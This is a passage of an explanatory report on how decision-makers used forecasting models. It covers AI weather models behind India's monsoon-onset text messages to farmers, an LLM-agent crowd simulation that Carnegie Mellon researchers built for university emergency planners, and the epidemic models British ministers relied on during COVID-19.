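| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Learned ensemble | Dropped: too slow to test on enough past years |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Learned, single forecast | Dropped: too weak several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | Fudan University | Learned, single forecast | Dropped: missed some onsets entirely |
| FuXi-S2S | Fudan University | Learned ensemble | Dropped: the team could not run it in real time |

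Few years were available for a fair test because most of the AI models were trained on data from 1979 to about 2018. That left six monsoons, from 2019 to 2024, and the training data for AIFS included some of those because it ran to 2022. India's rain-gauge records go back much further, so the team also tested most of the models on 1965 to 1978. Those years were outside the training data, but the forecasts' starting conditions were less accurate because there were few satellite observations.

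The team started runs twice a week from early May, as a working service would. Some earlier studies had started their runs shortly before a known onset, which makes it hard to detect when a model predicts rain too early. The baseline was the average historical onset date in each grid cell. Each cell is about 400 kilometres across, and ten cover the core monsoon zone in central India.

Masiwal and colleagues measured the average error in days, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. They needed all three because the average error counts only the runs in which a model predicts an onset. Suppose one model predicts an onset in four cases out of ten and is off by one day each time, while another predicts it in all ten and is off by three. The first has the smaller average error but gives no warning in six cases. Similarly, FuXi was competitive on other measures, but in some summers it never predicted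 an onset.

For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the baseline's. For forecasts 16 to 30 days ahead, most models did no better than the baseline or did worse.

### Accurate about the globe, less useful for sowing

Developers train these models to reduce average error across the globe, over steps of a few hours to a few days. A model can do that well and still poorly predict when the rains will start in one district. Masiwal and colleagues showed this difference by also scoring the models on a second definition of onset, based on large-scale winds. Up to 15 days ahead, every model beat the baseline on this measure, most by three to four days. Most still beat it at 16 to 30 days, when their advantage on local rainfall had mostly disappeared.

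An official who picked a model by its general reputation or level of detail could easily have picked the wrong one. According to Outlook Business, GraphCast is among the models that have matched or beaten leading physics-based systems on some predictions, but at 16 to 30 days it was the only model with larger date errors and more false alarms than the historical average in every test period. NeuralGCM, which the team chose, has by far the coarsest grid of the seven models, with cells about 300 kilometres wide.

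Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was consistently best in the benchmark, and that there were too few test years for a definitive ranking. The University of Chicago's account nevertheless claims that NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models". When the researchers added older years, GenCast did as well as or better than the other models, but it took roughly 100 times as much computing. Over 1 to 30 days, IFS had a better probability score than NeuralGCM, though it was worse at separating likely onset periods from unlikely ones. The two chosen models performed well enough and were practical to run, which is a sound reason for choosing them but a weaker claim than the university's.

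### Blending the models with what farmers know

The historical average is also a flawed baseline because it does not account for whether the rains have already started, which every farmer can see. Aitken and colleagues give the example of an area in central India where the rains have not come by 26 June. Based on the historical record, the chance that they start in the following week is 9 per cent, mainly because in most years they have already started by then. A farmer who can see that they have not started this year can exclude those years. On these figures, the rains have not started by 26 June in about 21.5 per cent of years, so the chance that they start in the next week is 9 divided by 21.5, or 42 per cent.

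Aitken and colleagues call this updated estimate the "evolving-expectations" model, and it is much harder to beat than the fixed average. After the first week or two, NeuralGCM could not consistently beat it, even once the team had corrected NeuralGCM's overconfidence. The benchmark's finding that some models had skill out to about 20 days was therefore partly a result of comparing them with a fixed average, which is not updated as the season goes on. Some farmers take an official forecast at face value, so sending them one that is worse than what they already know does harm.

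The team combined the two sources. For each grid cell, now about 200 kilometres across, a statistical model takes in the evolving-expectations probabilities for the next four weeks, along with the wettest five days and the driest ten days that each AI model predicts in each week. It then calculates the probability of onset in each of the four weeks and the probability of onset after that.

The weights come from past years and differ by week. An AI model's prediction of rain next week can count for more than the historical record, while its prediction of dry weather four weeks ahead counts for less. A predicted wet spell also counts for more at a time of year when true onsets are common, and for less when a dry spell often follows, so the blend restores the dry-spell condition that the benchmark had to leave out.

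To test the blend, the team predicted the monsoon's onset in each year from 2000 to 2024 using a version fitted to the other years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if onset came in that week, 0 if it did not). One week ahead, the blend's score was about 15 per cent better than that of the evolving-expectations model. The advantage shrank in forecasts further ahead but lasted up to four weeks. For 1965 to 1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted up to three weeks.

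Aitken and colleagues wanted to issue probabilities because farmers face different risks. A 30 per cent chance of a false start may be too much for a family that would lose its livelihood if the crop failed, but acceptable to one with a steady wage. A plain "sow" or "wait" would apply one threshold to 38 million people. The researchers use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to show that, on average, farmers do at least as well with calibrated probabilities as with a yes-or-no message made from them. The text messages still simplified the forecast, giving the two weeks in which the monsoon was most likely to begin, or a single week if its probability was above 65 per cent.

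### The pause of 2025

The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May 2025, eight days early, but its advance had stalled by 29 May and did not resume for more than two weeks. The early arrival could have led farmers further north to expect early rain too. Starting from the weather of 20 May, both AIFS and NeuralGCM predicted the early rain in the south and then almost three dry weeks across much of central India.

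Masiwal and colleagues scored the two models separately on the 2025 season in the core monsoon zone:

| Measure | Days ahead | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 1–15 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| False alarm rate | 1–15 | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate | 1–15 | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error (days) | 16–30 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| False alarm rate | 16–30 | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
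| Miss rate | 16–30 | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

AIFS had slightly smaller errors and fewer false alarms in the first two weeks, but after that it was worse than the historical average on every measure. NeuralGCM kept its advantage in average error and misses. An official who trusted AIFS's later forecasts as much as its earlier ones would have trusted the later ones far too much.

The blended forecast's Brier score was about 20 per cent better than the fixed historical average's. The team archived the forecasts publicly as they produced them, so nobody could have improved them afterwards. But Aitken and colleagues explain that the blend was about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year. Its advantage was large because the historical average did so badly. In a more ordinary season, an equally good forecast would have given farmers less new information.

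The monsoon departed from its usual pattern that season, so the season was a good test of whether the models could do more than reproduce the average. It provided little evidence about their calibration, because only 28 grid cells received forecasts and the same pause in the monsoon affected many of them.

Some messages also came too late. In seven cells, the rains had started before any forecast went out, by the agricultural definition. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after the start. The ministry's partners had agreed to keep sending messages until the IMD declared onset over at least half of a cell, and the IMD uses a different definition of onset. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the score. That is reasonable for judging the model, but a farmer who was told to expect rain that had already arrived would think less of the service.

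The paper on the blended forecast has ten authors, all of whom are among the benchmark's twelve, so the people who evaluated the models also built the product. They could not easily have skewed the scores, because the outcomes came from the IMD's rain gauges and the code and forecasts are public. They had more freedom to choose how to define onset, which baseline to use and which places to cover. They picked the grid cells partly because the AI models did well there, which is reasonable for a forecast service but means that the scores do not apply to the rest of India.

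Aitken and colleagues acknowledge other sources of bias. Most of the years from 2000 to 2024 were in the AI models' training data. The team had also used 1965 to 1978 to help choose the models, and a model chosen for scoring best has usually had some luck. They argue that these effects are small. They also published the unfavorable finding that the AI models' forecasts were not good enough to send out on their own. An outside group could rescore the archived forecasts with other definitions and baselines, which would be more useful to the ministry than further assurances from the team.

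### Farmers who changed their plans

India's Press Information Bureau, which publishes government announcements, reported that 31 to 52 per cent of surveyed farmers adjusted their land preparation and sowing because of the forecasts. The range appears to come from telephone surveys in the states of Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, the organisers selected 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh, and staff at the government's farmer call centres made the calls.

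Many farmers who answered the phone said they had used the forecast, but these figures do not show how many of the 38 million did, because the sample covers only two of the 13 states and people who answer may be more interested than those who don't. Some farmers may also have wanted to please a government caller. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have changed their plans anyway after watching the sky or talking to neighbours.

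In a trial in the state of Odisha, the state government randomly chose 57 administrative blocks to receive the forecast by recorded voice call. Farmers in the comparison group, the other 60 or so blocks, still received the ministry's text messages (Harigaya 2025, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*). The trial can therefore measure what a voice call adds to a text message, but not the effect of receiving a forecast compared with receiving none. The researchers registered the trial in October 2025, after the first round of surveys in August, so the registration gives less protection than usual against choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

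Aitken and colleagues defend measuring a forecast's value by whether it changes decisions, because harvests and incomes depend on many other things and a good forecast can even lower average income. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. Drought insurance is too expensive to buy every year. A forecast that identifies the risky years lets the farmer buy it only then. Average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but the farmer is better off because the worst years are less ruinous.

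The argument holds only if the forecast is well calibrated and includes what farmers already know. Otherwise, a farmer who changes plans because of it may be making a mistake. The figure of 31 to 52 per cent measures reliance, and whether that reliance was justified depends on the forecast's record, which covers only one live season. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more profitable crops because of the forecast. He told the University of Chicago that it had been accurate and that he would rely on such information in future. The same switch could cost him a good deal in a year when the forecast is wrong.

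### A late and dry 2026

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own AI-based forecast, developed in consultation with the agriculture ministry. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that it covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. Every Wednesday it gives probabilities for the monsoon's advance up to four weeks ahead. The forecast looks more useful to a farmer because a block is much smaller than the Chicago team's grid cells, but the finer detail does not make it more accurate.

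Jitendra Singh, the earth sciences minister, gave its error margin as around four days. That figure is hard to use without knowing how far ahead it applies. In the 2025 scores, a four-day error would have been larger than either AI model's for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, and smaller than both models' for forecasts two to four weeks ahead.

The monsoon then reached Kerala about nine days after the IMD's predicted date, which was about five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin of error, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). The Kerala forecast is separate from the new AI system's block-level forecast, but both had a margin of about four days, and someone who confused them might have blamed the AI system for the miss. Sharma (2026) reports in *June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall* that India received 99.5 millimetres of rain in June, compared with a normal 165.3, making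 it the driest June since 2014.

The IMD missed the Kerala date but did much better on the season's total rainfall. In April it predicted 92 per cent of average rainfall, and it later lowered this to 90 per cent (Prokerala, *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon*, 2026). By 29 September rainfall was 12 per cent below normal (Dayanidhi, *Monsoon 2026 report card*, 2026), about two percentage points from the revised forecast. An official deciding how far to trust the IMD would have done better to judge each forecast separately.

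It is not clear how well the block-level forecast performed. In August a junior agriculture minister told parliament that the IMD's AI-based advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers, but that the government had not specifically assessed AI's effect on farming (IndiAgri, *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact*, 2026). Aitken and colleagues had said they would archive their blended forecasts for 2026 too, but by early December neither they nor the IMD appeared to have published a score for the season. Such a score would be especially informative because the 2026 monsoon came late and brought little rain in its first month, whereas the 2025 monsoon came early and then stalled.

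## University emergency planners and a simulated crowd of 13,000

People who plan for a bomb threat at a graduation ceremony may never see their plans tested by a real one. Between May 2024 and August 2025, Li, Das and Shirado, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, built a crowd simulation for a team of these planners, using a large language model (LLM) to decide where each simulated person goes. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy?* (2025) reports that the planners rejected the first version, came to trust a later one after comparing it with a real ceremony, and then changed some of their emergency procedures. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which a policymaking body had used an LLM agent simulation in its decisions.

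They worked mainly with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team: two senior directors, a director of social media and two emergency specialists. The paper does not name the university, but the ceremony it describes appears to be Carnegie Mellon's, held in Gesling Stadium on 11 May 2025 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025). The team writes evacuation procedures and trains the volunteers who direct the crowd. After each major event, it also writes an after-action report to guide planning for later ones.

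### A simulation nobody could check

The first version dealt with rumours, because the planners had named communication as one of their main worries. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to generate 100 simulated students' reactions to lockdown notices and stay-home orders. Each student had a written personality. An anxious one, for example, might read a dormitory restriction as a violation of her rights and post an angry message. Changing the wording of a notice changed what the simulated students posted and which of them complied.

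Three planners saw the results in October 2024. (One version of the paper says October 2025, but Li and colleagues had posted it by September 2025.) The planners agreed that the problem mattered but saw no way to tell whether the simulation was right. Much of the talk in a real emergency happens in private channels, and they had little data from past emergencies. One senior director warned that acting on such results could be dangerous when the stakes were high and suggested starting with a low-risk use.

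The design gave them good reason for doubt. Every message a simulated student shared went to a random 70 per cent of the population. That percentage heavily affects how far a rumour spreads, and the team had no data to set it.

Planners find a simulation useful only where they can check some of its output against data or their own experience, a requirement Li and colleagues call a *validation filter*. The researchers therefore chose to simulate the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which passed this filter. It is the university's largest gathering, and the planners are responsible for its safety. It also takes place every year, so the researchers could film how the crowd moves.

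The filter keeps planners from believing things they cannot test, but it also steers them towards questions that are easy to check, which are not always the most important. The planners' problem with rumours remained unsolved. They could have run the rumour model under many assumptions, as in exploratory modelling, and looked for wordings that did badly under most of them.

### From 500 students to a whole stadium

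| Version | Reviewed | Agents | What it simulated | Planners' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2024 | 100 | Students reading and sharing messages | Rejected, since nobody could check it |
| 2 | Early April 2025 | 500 | Students leaving a bare rectangle by its corners | Too abstract to use |
| 3 | Late April 2025 | 3,000 | Students in the real stadium layout, with 8 coordinators | Used to train volunteers |
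| 4 | June 2025 | Nearly 13,000 | Students, families and friends, with 50 coordinators | Judged to match the real ceremony |
| 5 | August 2025 | Nearly 13,000 | Storms and bomb threats, with changes to exits, messages and coordinators | Two proposals adopted, one sent for review |

The planners objected that the 500-student version had no aisles, no crush where people met, and no coordinators, the volunteers who direct people towards exits. They also objected that the announcement wasn't the university's own. One specialist asked whether the researchers had thought about people with disabilities, who might need the exit with a ramp. Li and colleagues had been concentrating on the agents and the language model, but most of the objections concerned the setting. They list this among their main findings as *the details matter*.

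The planners' attitude changed within weeks once the stadium looked right. At the end of April the senior director watched part of a run, asked to see the rest, and began suggesting moving volunteers closer to the seats, because that is where people choose an exit. A specialist thought the recordings would be good for training. The team showed them to volunteers instead of static slides before the May ceremony.

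This first practical use came before anyone had compared the simulation with a real ceremony, which seems to conflict with the validation filter. The training videos also showed only students and coordinators. When the researchers attended the ceremony in May, they found that most of the crowd were family members, that many students went straight to look for them, and that the worst congestion formed around the family seating. Volunteers may therefore have learned from the videos to expect a crush in the wrong place. Training was the sort of low-risk use the senior director had asked for, but an animation of a familiar stadium can be very convincing even when it is inaccurate.

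### How the final system worked

After the ceremony, the researchers added families and friends to the simulation and raised the number of agents to nearly 13,000. They used GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, for the agents' decisions and messages. In each round, the program sends the model an agent's location, who is nearby, the distance to each of the four exits, any nearby coordinator's recommendation, and what the agent's family or friends have been saying. The model returns a message to the group and, once the agent has decided, a destination, which can be one of the four exits or one of eight areas inside the stadium.

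Fixed rules then control how agents move. On a map 2,400 pixels wide, an agent moves 24 pixels per round, or 16 if it has a mobility need, and slides along any obstacle in its way. It keeps full speed with up to four people close by and moves very slowly with about 30. If it passes within 50 pixels of a coordinator who recommends a different exit, its whole group has a 50 per cent chance of stopping to reconsider. Agents also move up to a third faster near a coordinator.

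The language model determines where people go and whom they wait for, while ordinary code sets how fast they get there and how often they listen to a volunteer. The system's evacuation times depend on both, so a planner who trusts them is also trusting the figures of 50 pixels and 50 per cent.

### Comparing the simulation with the ceremony

In June 2025, three planners compared a simulation of a non-emergency exit to their memories and recordings of the May ceremony. The senior director said the simulation mirrored the 20 minutes the real crowd had taken to leave, and that this gave the team "some baseline trust". A specialist recognised the places where people lingered and called the simulation a close reflection "because they're talking to each other".

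This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The planners judged the match by eye, and the researchers had just rebuilt the simulation using what they had seen at the same ceremony. A fair test would have used a ceremony that had not informed the design. The 20 minutes are also hard to interpret. The rules give speed in pixels per round, so someone had to decide how many seconds a round represents. If the researchers chose that figure to make the total match, the match doesn't show that the simulation is accurate.

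Li, Shirado and Patrick Zhao of Simon Fraser University in Canada later made a stricter comparison using new models (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026, in *Model Capacity Frontier*). They filmed the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies from the press box and estimated where people were every ten seconds for 25 minutes in the part of the stadium that was clearest on film. They then scored three simulations against the film. In the conventional one, each agent waits for a while and then walks to the nearest exit. In the second, a newer language model, GPT-6 Luna, chooses each agent's exit, and families can coordinate. The third adds the option of meeting somewhere in the stadium and staying for a while.

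The table shows the median change in error for the two language-model versions relative to the conventional one, over 16 matched settings. The direction score ranges from 0 (simulated and real people walk the same way) to 2 (they walk in opposite directions).

| Version | Number of people present | Where they were | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses exits | 81 people worse | 0.91 metres worse | 0.31 better |
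| Language model, with gathering | 223 people better | 0.45 metres better | 0.13 better |

Adding a language model therefore made two of the three measures worse until the researchers also gave the agents a way to gather. The conventional model already emptied the area too fast. Its crowd halved in 7.8 minutes, compared with more than 11 in both real ceremonies, where people stayed to meet relatives and take photographs. The simulated agents had all headed for the nearest exit, and the resulting jams slowed them down. When the language model spread them over more exits, the jams eased and the area emptied even faster.

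The conventional model's timing was accurate partly because one error offset another. Someone who checked only how fast the stadium emptied would have missed this. The offset matters in an emergency, when people stop taking photographs but jams can still form.

Zhao and colleagues also make part of the comparison with a conventional crowd model that was missing from the original study. The results favour the language model with gathering, but not decisively. The researchers chose the meeting places partly from the ceremonies they then used for scoring, and they ran each language-model setting only once. The conventional model's best setting still placed people more accurately than any setting of the version with gathering. Nobody has tested a conventional model with gathering added, so the improvement may come more from the gathering than from the language model. Zhao and colleagues plan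 to test their final version on the 2027 ceremony, the first it has not already been fitted to.

### Three proposals

Once they had the planners' trust, the researchers simulated the emergencies the team had asked about: severe weather, with every exit open, and a bomb threat that closed off part of the stadium. They varied the announcement, the coordinators' positions and the number of exits, and measured how long it took 80 per cent of the agents to leave, the figure the planners cared about most.

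Opening an unused exit at the northwest corner cut that time by 23.0 per cent. Moving the coordinators had little effect, even in a layout that put them nearer the seats, similar to what the senior director had suggested in April after watching a single run. A specialist proposed another exit behind the stage, but the team dropped it after it was less effective in the simulation than the northwest one.

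The result for the northwest exit is believable, partly because simple arithmetic can estimate it without a simulation. If four exits are equally busy and people are held up only there, a fifth exit that takes its share of the crowd cuts the time by 20 per cent. The coordinator result is much less certain because it depends on how often people obey a volunteer and from how far away, and the researchers set both by rule. If frightened people follow instructions nine times in ten instead of five, the volunteers' positions might matter a lot.

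A plan could also score well on the 80 per cent measure while leaving every student with accessibility needs in the stadium. The researchers added 44 such students to the simulation, about 0.3 per cent of the crowd.

The team adopted two proposals in August 2025. Coordinators now learn to guide people far from a threat as well as those nearby, and procedures and training now differ by type of emergency. The northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review. Local police take command in a bomb threat or a shooting, which limits what the planners can change for those cases.

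These decisions were more cautious than the enthusiasm in the meetings suggested. Both adopted changes are cheap and easy to reverse, and a planner could defend either without mentioning the simulation. The exit, which involves building work, went to people who would check it in other ways. The decisions fit Harper and colleagues' account of trust well, in which people act on a result when their trust exceeds the risk they see. The weak spot is the exit behind the stage, because the team is unlikely ever to find out if the simulation was wrong about it.

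### From a calm exit to an emergency

Li and colleagues call the step from the May ceremony to the August proposals a *trust bootstrap*. Planners most need a simulation for events they cannot observe, but they trust it only where they can check it. In this study, the simulation matched a routine exit, which gave the planners enough confidence to use it for emergencies. This is well supported as a description of what they did, but whether they were right to do it is a separate question.

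Suppose a planner picks at random from 200 simulations, of which 100 predict emergencies correctly and 100 do not. Of the 100 good simulations, 95 also match a calm exit. If 80 of the bad ones match it too, then 95 of the 175 matching simulations are good, so a match raises her confidence that she picked a good one only from 50 to 54 per cent. If just 20 of the bad ones match, her confidence rises to 83 per cent.

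| Bad simulations that match a calm exit | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in 100 | 54% | 20% |
| 20 in 100 | 83% | 6% |

The value of a passed test depends on how easily a bad simulation could pass it. In the upper row, a failure is far more informative than a success. The planners were therefore right to insist on the routine test and reject versions that looked wrong, but they had less reason to gain confidence when a version passed.

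Nobody has measured the real rate, but it is probably closer to 80 in 100 than to 20. A calm exit depends largely on the number of people, the layout and walking speeds, and a simulation can get all of these right and still be badly wrong about fear. Matching an outcome is also weak evidence that the simulation produced it the way a real crowd would. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) borrows the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers correctly even though most people don't multiply that way.

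The planners themselves later found a case of this kind. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) gave five members of the same team a successor tool that let them change a simulated emergency while it ran. When they simulated a gunman in the stadium, the agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner used the tool to question the agents and found that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. She thought people under fire would be unlikely to do that.

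In June 2025 a specialist had praised the earlier simulation because the agents talked to each other. Families do talk when deciding where to meet after a ceremony, so this behavior made the calm exit convincing, but it made the shooting unconvincing. The successor tool uses a smaller language model and more detailed movement rules, so its faults do not necessarily apply to the 2025 system. But groups in that system also talk before they move, so this objection seems to apply to both.

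Wang, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations*, where they placed 80 language-model agents in a simulated school with a gunman. The agents almost always ran if an exit was accessible or hid if a hiding place was near. Crisis-response experts had expected 12 per cent of people to freeze and 10 per cent to fight. Rewriting the agents' personalities cut the difference from the experts' figures by 84 per cent on average, but those figures are themselves estimates. As *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) points out, behaviour in disasters is hard to observe and often unethical to study, so it remains uncertain how well such agents work for emergencies.

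The planner who objected to the orderly groups was using the tool well. In Lee and See's terms, her trust had specificity, because she kept using the simulation but did not believe this part of it. She could spot the mistake because it was visible and she had a firm idea of how people behave under fire. A subtler mistake, such as agents who obey announcements a little too readily, could go unnoticed and still change which plan looks best.

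A better test would compare the simulation with something closer to an emergency, such as a fire drill or a real evacuation of a stadium before a thunderstorm. Suppose only 20 in 100 of the bad simulations that had matched a calm exit would also pass this test. The team could then be about 85 per cent confident in a simulation that passed both, compared with 54 per cent after the calm exit alone. Testing against another calm ceremony would add little, because most bad simulations that had matched the first would match that one too.

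Under the cost-loss rule, an inexpensive precaution can be worth taking even when confidence is low, at 54 per cent or much less. But the rule assumes that if the model is wrong, planners lose only what they spent on the precaution. An evacuation route based on a wrong prediction could do far more harm by leading people towards a gunman.

### Learning from mistakes in a simulation

A more persuasive defence of the tool is that it can help planners even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found that planners often could not say in advance what a simulation needed, but quickly noticed what was missing when they saw one. They call this the "fix-it" response, and recommend showing people rough versions and asking what is missing. The question about the ramp arose this way.

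In the successor tool's shooter scenario, a planner saw agents with accessibility needs cross the entire stadium because only one exit they could use was available. She said the university could not have people crossing the field under fire to reach a ramp. According to Li, Shirado and colleagues, the team had never raised this problem in its tabletop exercises, in which planners talk through an emergency around a map. Anyone can confirm the problem by looking at the exits, so it doesn't matter whether the agents behaved realistically. Bankes wanted computer models to be used in much this way, to help people find an argument that doesn't depend on the model.

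This method is limited because planners can only correct what they notice. The planners work at the ceremony every year, but the objections Li and colleagues report from the two April reviews do not mention families. A visit to the real event was needed to reveal that most of the crowd was missing from the simulation.

Repeated correction also makes the planners' later judgments a weaker test of the simulation. Each time the researchers fix what the planners find odd, the simulation moves closer to what the planners already believe. When the planners then say it looks right, they are partly recognising their own advice. One planner who used the successor tool was frustrated at first when agents ignored his announcement and kept walking towards a fire, but he then decided that his expectations had been a bias: "If you already know where they're gonna go, why do we need the simulation?"

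It is unclear whether he was right to change his mind. Real people may well ignore announcements, but the agents may also have done so because of a quirk in the language model. Li, Shirado and colleagues argue that planners can tell the difference by reading the agents' stated reasons. Those reasons can reveal a fault in the set-up, as they did with the orderly groups, but they cannot show what real people would do because they come from the same language model. Another planner found the agents' answers too similar to one another, which casts doubt on how many distinct people the 12,000 agents represented.

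The original study's last finding is that the tool and the planners' requirements developed together, with the planners' focus moving from rumours to exits. The researchers set out to inform policy, but the senior director explained that the policy, protecting life and property, never changes and that only the procedures do. The researchers then looked for procedures that the team could alter and the simulation could represent. This made the tool more useful, but some of its fit with the planners' requirements came from choosing questions to suit it.

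### What the tool was for

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one team at one university and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. No emergency occurred at the ceremony, so the tool's emergency results are all untested. The researchers also built the tool, ran the meetings and analysed the transcripts. Planners who have worked with friendly researchers for 16 months may be reluctant to criticise the tool, although these planners were blunt about the early versions. Independent interviewers would have provided better evidence of how far the team trusted the tool.

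They reply to sceptics that the simulation helped the team explore options, bring out unspoken knowledge and train volunteers, and that it did not make forecasts or replace the planners' judgement. Li, Shirado and colleagues are more explicit about the successor, writing that it is "not intended to produce calibrated forecasts" and that nobody should read its results as such.

That answer works for some of the uses. A volunteer can learn her role from a video that has the crowd slightly wrong, and the problem with the ramp is real however the simulated crowd behaves. But the answer does not cover the 23.0 per cent faster evacuation or the rejection of the exit behind the stage, because both rest on predictions about what a crowd would do. Even the successor tool counts casualties, and Li, Shirado and colleagues report that the planners' joint session had the fewest deaths. The number of deaths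 depends on settings such as how much approaching police disrupt a gunman, for which the researchers say they had no public source.

The trust bootstrap also fits poorly with this defence. If the simulation serves only to suggest ideas, the planners can judge each idea on its merits and hardly need the simulation to match the ceremony. They need the match when they want to believe a result they can't check in any other way, and matching a calm exit is weak evidence for such a result. Li and colleagues themselves warn that errors and biases may escape notice as trust grows. For the northwest exit, the team has a chance to find them during the feasibility review, before it opens a gate.

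## British ministers and epidemic models during COVID-19

British ministers in the COVID-19 pandemic had new counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths every day, whereas the stadium planners had no emergency to check their simulation against. But the counts seldom showed whether a model had been right, because ministers and the public kept changing what they did in response to the models' results.

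The epidemic models were mechanistic simulations, not AI. Scientists specified how infection passes between people, and a computer calculated the consequences. Their use in Britain is one of the best-documented cases of ministers repeatedly using models under pressure, because a public inquiry has questioned ministers, advisers and modellers and published many of their papers.

### From contacts to deaths

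The best-known model, CovidSim, came from Imperial College London, where the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson led the COVID-19 team. Scientists first developed this agent-based model to plan for pandemic influenza. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) describes the COVID-19 version, which uses census and other data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces across Great Britain. Infectious people can infect others in these places or through random contact in the community. With the team's settings, about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

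The team assumed an R0 of 2.4, meaning that each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average when nobody was immune. It based its estimates of severity mainly on Chinese cases. In the model, 44 of every 1,000 infected people went to hospital, about 13 of those 44 needed critical care, and 9 of the 1,000 died.

To simulate a policy, the modellers change the contact rates and assume how many people will comply. Under household quarantine, for example, everyone living with a sick person stays at home for 14 days, with 75 per cent less contact in the community and twice as much within the household. The modellers assumed that half of households would comply.

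With no measures and no change in behaviour, 81 per cent of the simulated population caught the virus and 510,000 people died. Simple arithmetic gives a similar death toll. If 81 per cent of 65 million people are infected, that is about 53 million infections, and if 0.9 per cent of those infected die, that is about 474,000 deaths. About 695,000 of those infected would need critical care for ten days each. Even if admissions were spread uniformly over three months, these patients would fill 77,000 beds at a time, and Great Britain could provide about 5,000.

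To conclude that hospitals would run out of beds, a minister therefore had to believe only the estimates of how easily the virus spread and how often it caused severe illness. The simulated schools and offices mattered more for comparing measures, such as closing schools or quarantining households.

### From modelling groups to ministers

Ministers rarely dealt directly with the modellers. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the inquiry that he had no meetings or discussions with UK ministers during the pandemic. University groups took their results to SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers that compared them and agreed a joint view. SPI-M-O passed this view to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which combined it with evidence from other fields. SAGE's two chairs, the government's chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and England's chief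 medical officer Chris Whitty, then briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

*Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official technical report on the pandemic, describes three kinds of output that looked forward in time:

| Output | How far ahead | What it assumed | Treatment of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections | A few weeks | Current trends continue | Combined statistically |
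| Medium-term scenarios | A set period after a policy change | Transmission takes one of several chosen values | Combined statistically |
| Long-term scenarios | Several weeks to months | Many things about the virus, policy and behaviour | Compared but not combined |

Good evidence supports combining short-range forecasts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 27 models against recorded deaths. About a third did no better than a naive baseline, while a combination of all the teams' forecasts had the best overall accuracy. SPI-M-O gave every model equal weight when it combined estimates of R, the average number of people each case infects. The hurricane forecasters' HCCA, by contrast, weights models by past performance.

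Combining models cannot remove an error that they all share. In October 2020, for instance, every model in SPI-M-O's winter scenarios assumed that infection gave complete and permanent immunity, and the models' agreement on other matters was not evidence for that assumption.

More recently, AI has begun to write forecasting models of this kind. Aygün and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a language model to write and repeatedly revise programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. In a test on past data, 14 of the programs outscored the official ensemble forecast. Better short-range forecasts would help a health minister plan staffing, but she could not use them to predict the effects of an untried policy.

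SPI-M-O's joint view also had a drawback. Hallett (2025), the judge who chairs the inquiry, found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE's minutes left out dissenting opinions and only occasionally stated the group's confidence. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that presenting a single view gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, replied that ministers faced with several opinions would ask Vallance and Whitty which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person's judgement. Hallett judged that the consensus worked well on balance, but wants future minutes to state the group's confidence and explain what causes the uncertainty. This seems right, because a minister acting on a single view still needs to know how firmly the experts hold it.

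### March 2020: Report 9

Until mid-March 2020 the government planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it, a strategy called mitigation. In CovidSim, the best mitigation package combined isolation of the sick, household quarantine and social distancing by the over-70s. It halved deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but that peak was still eight times capacity. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that only suppression was viable. This meant pushing R below 1 and keeping strict measures in force for much of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more.

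They had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days. Experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the estimated demand for critical care, and the National Health Service had become more certain of how many beds it could add. Ministers who changed their minds in mid-March had a good reason, because an important input had changed.

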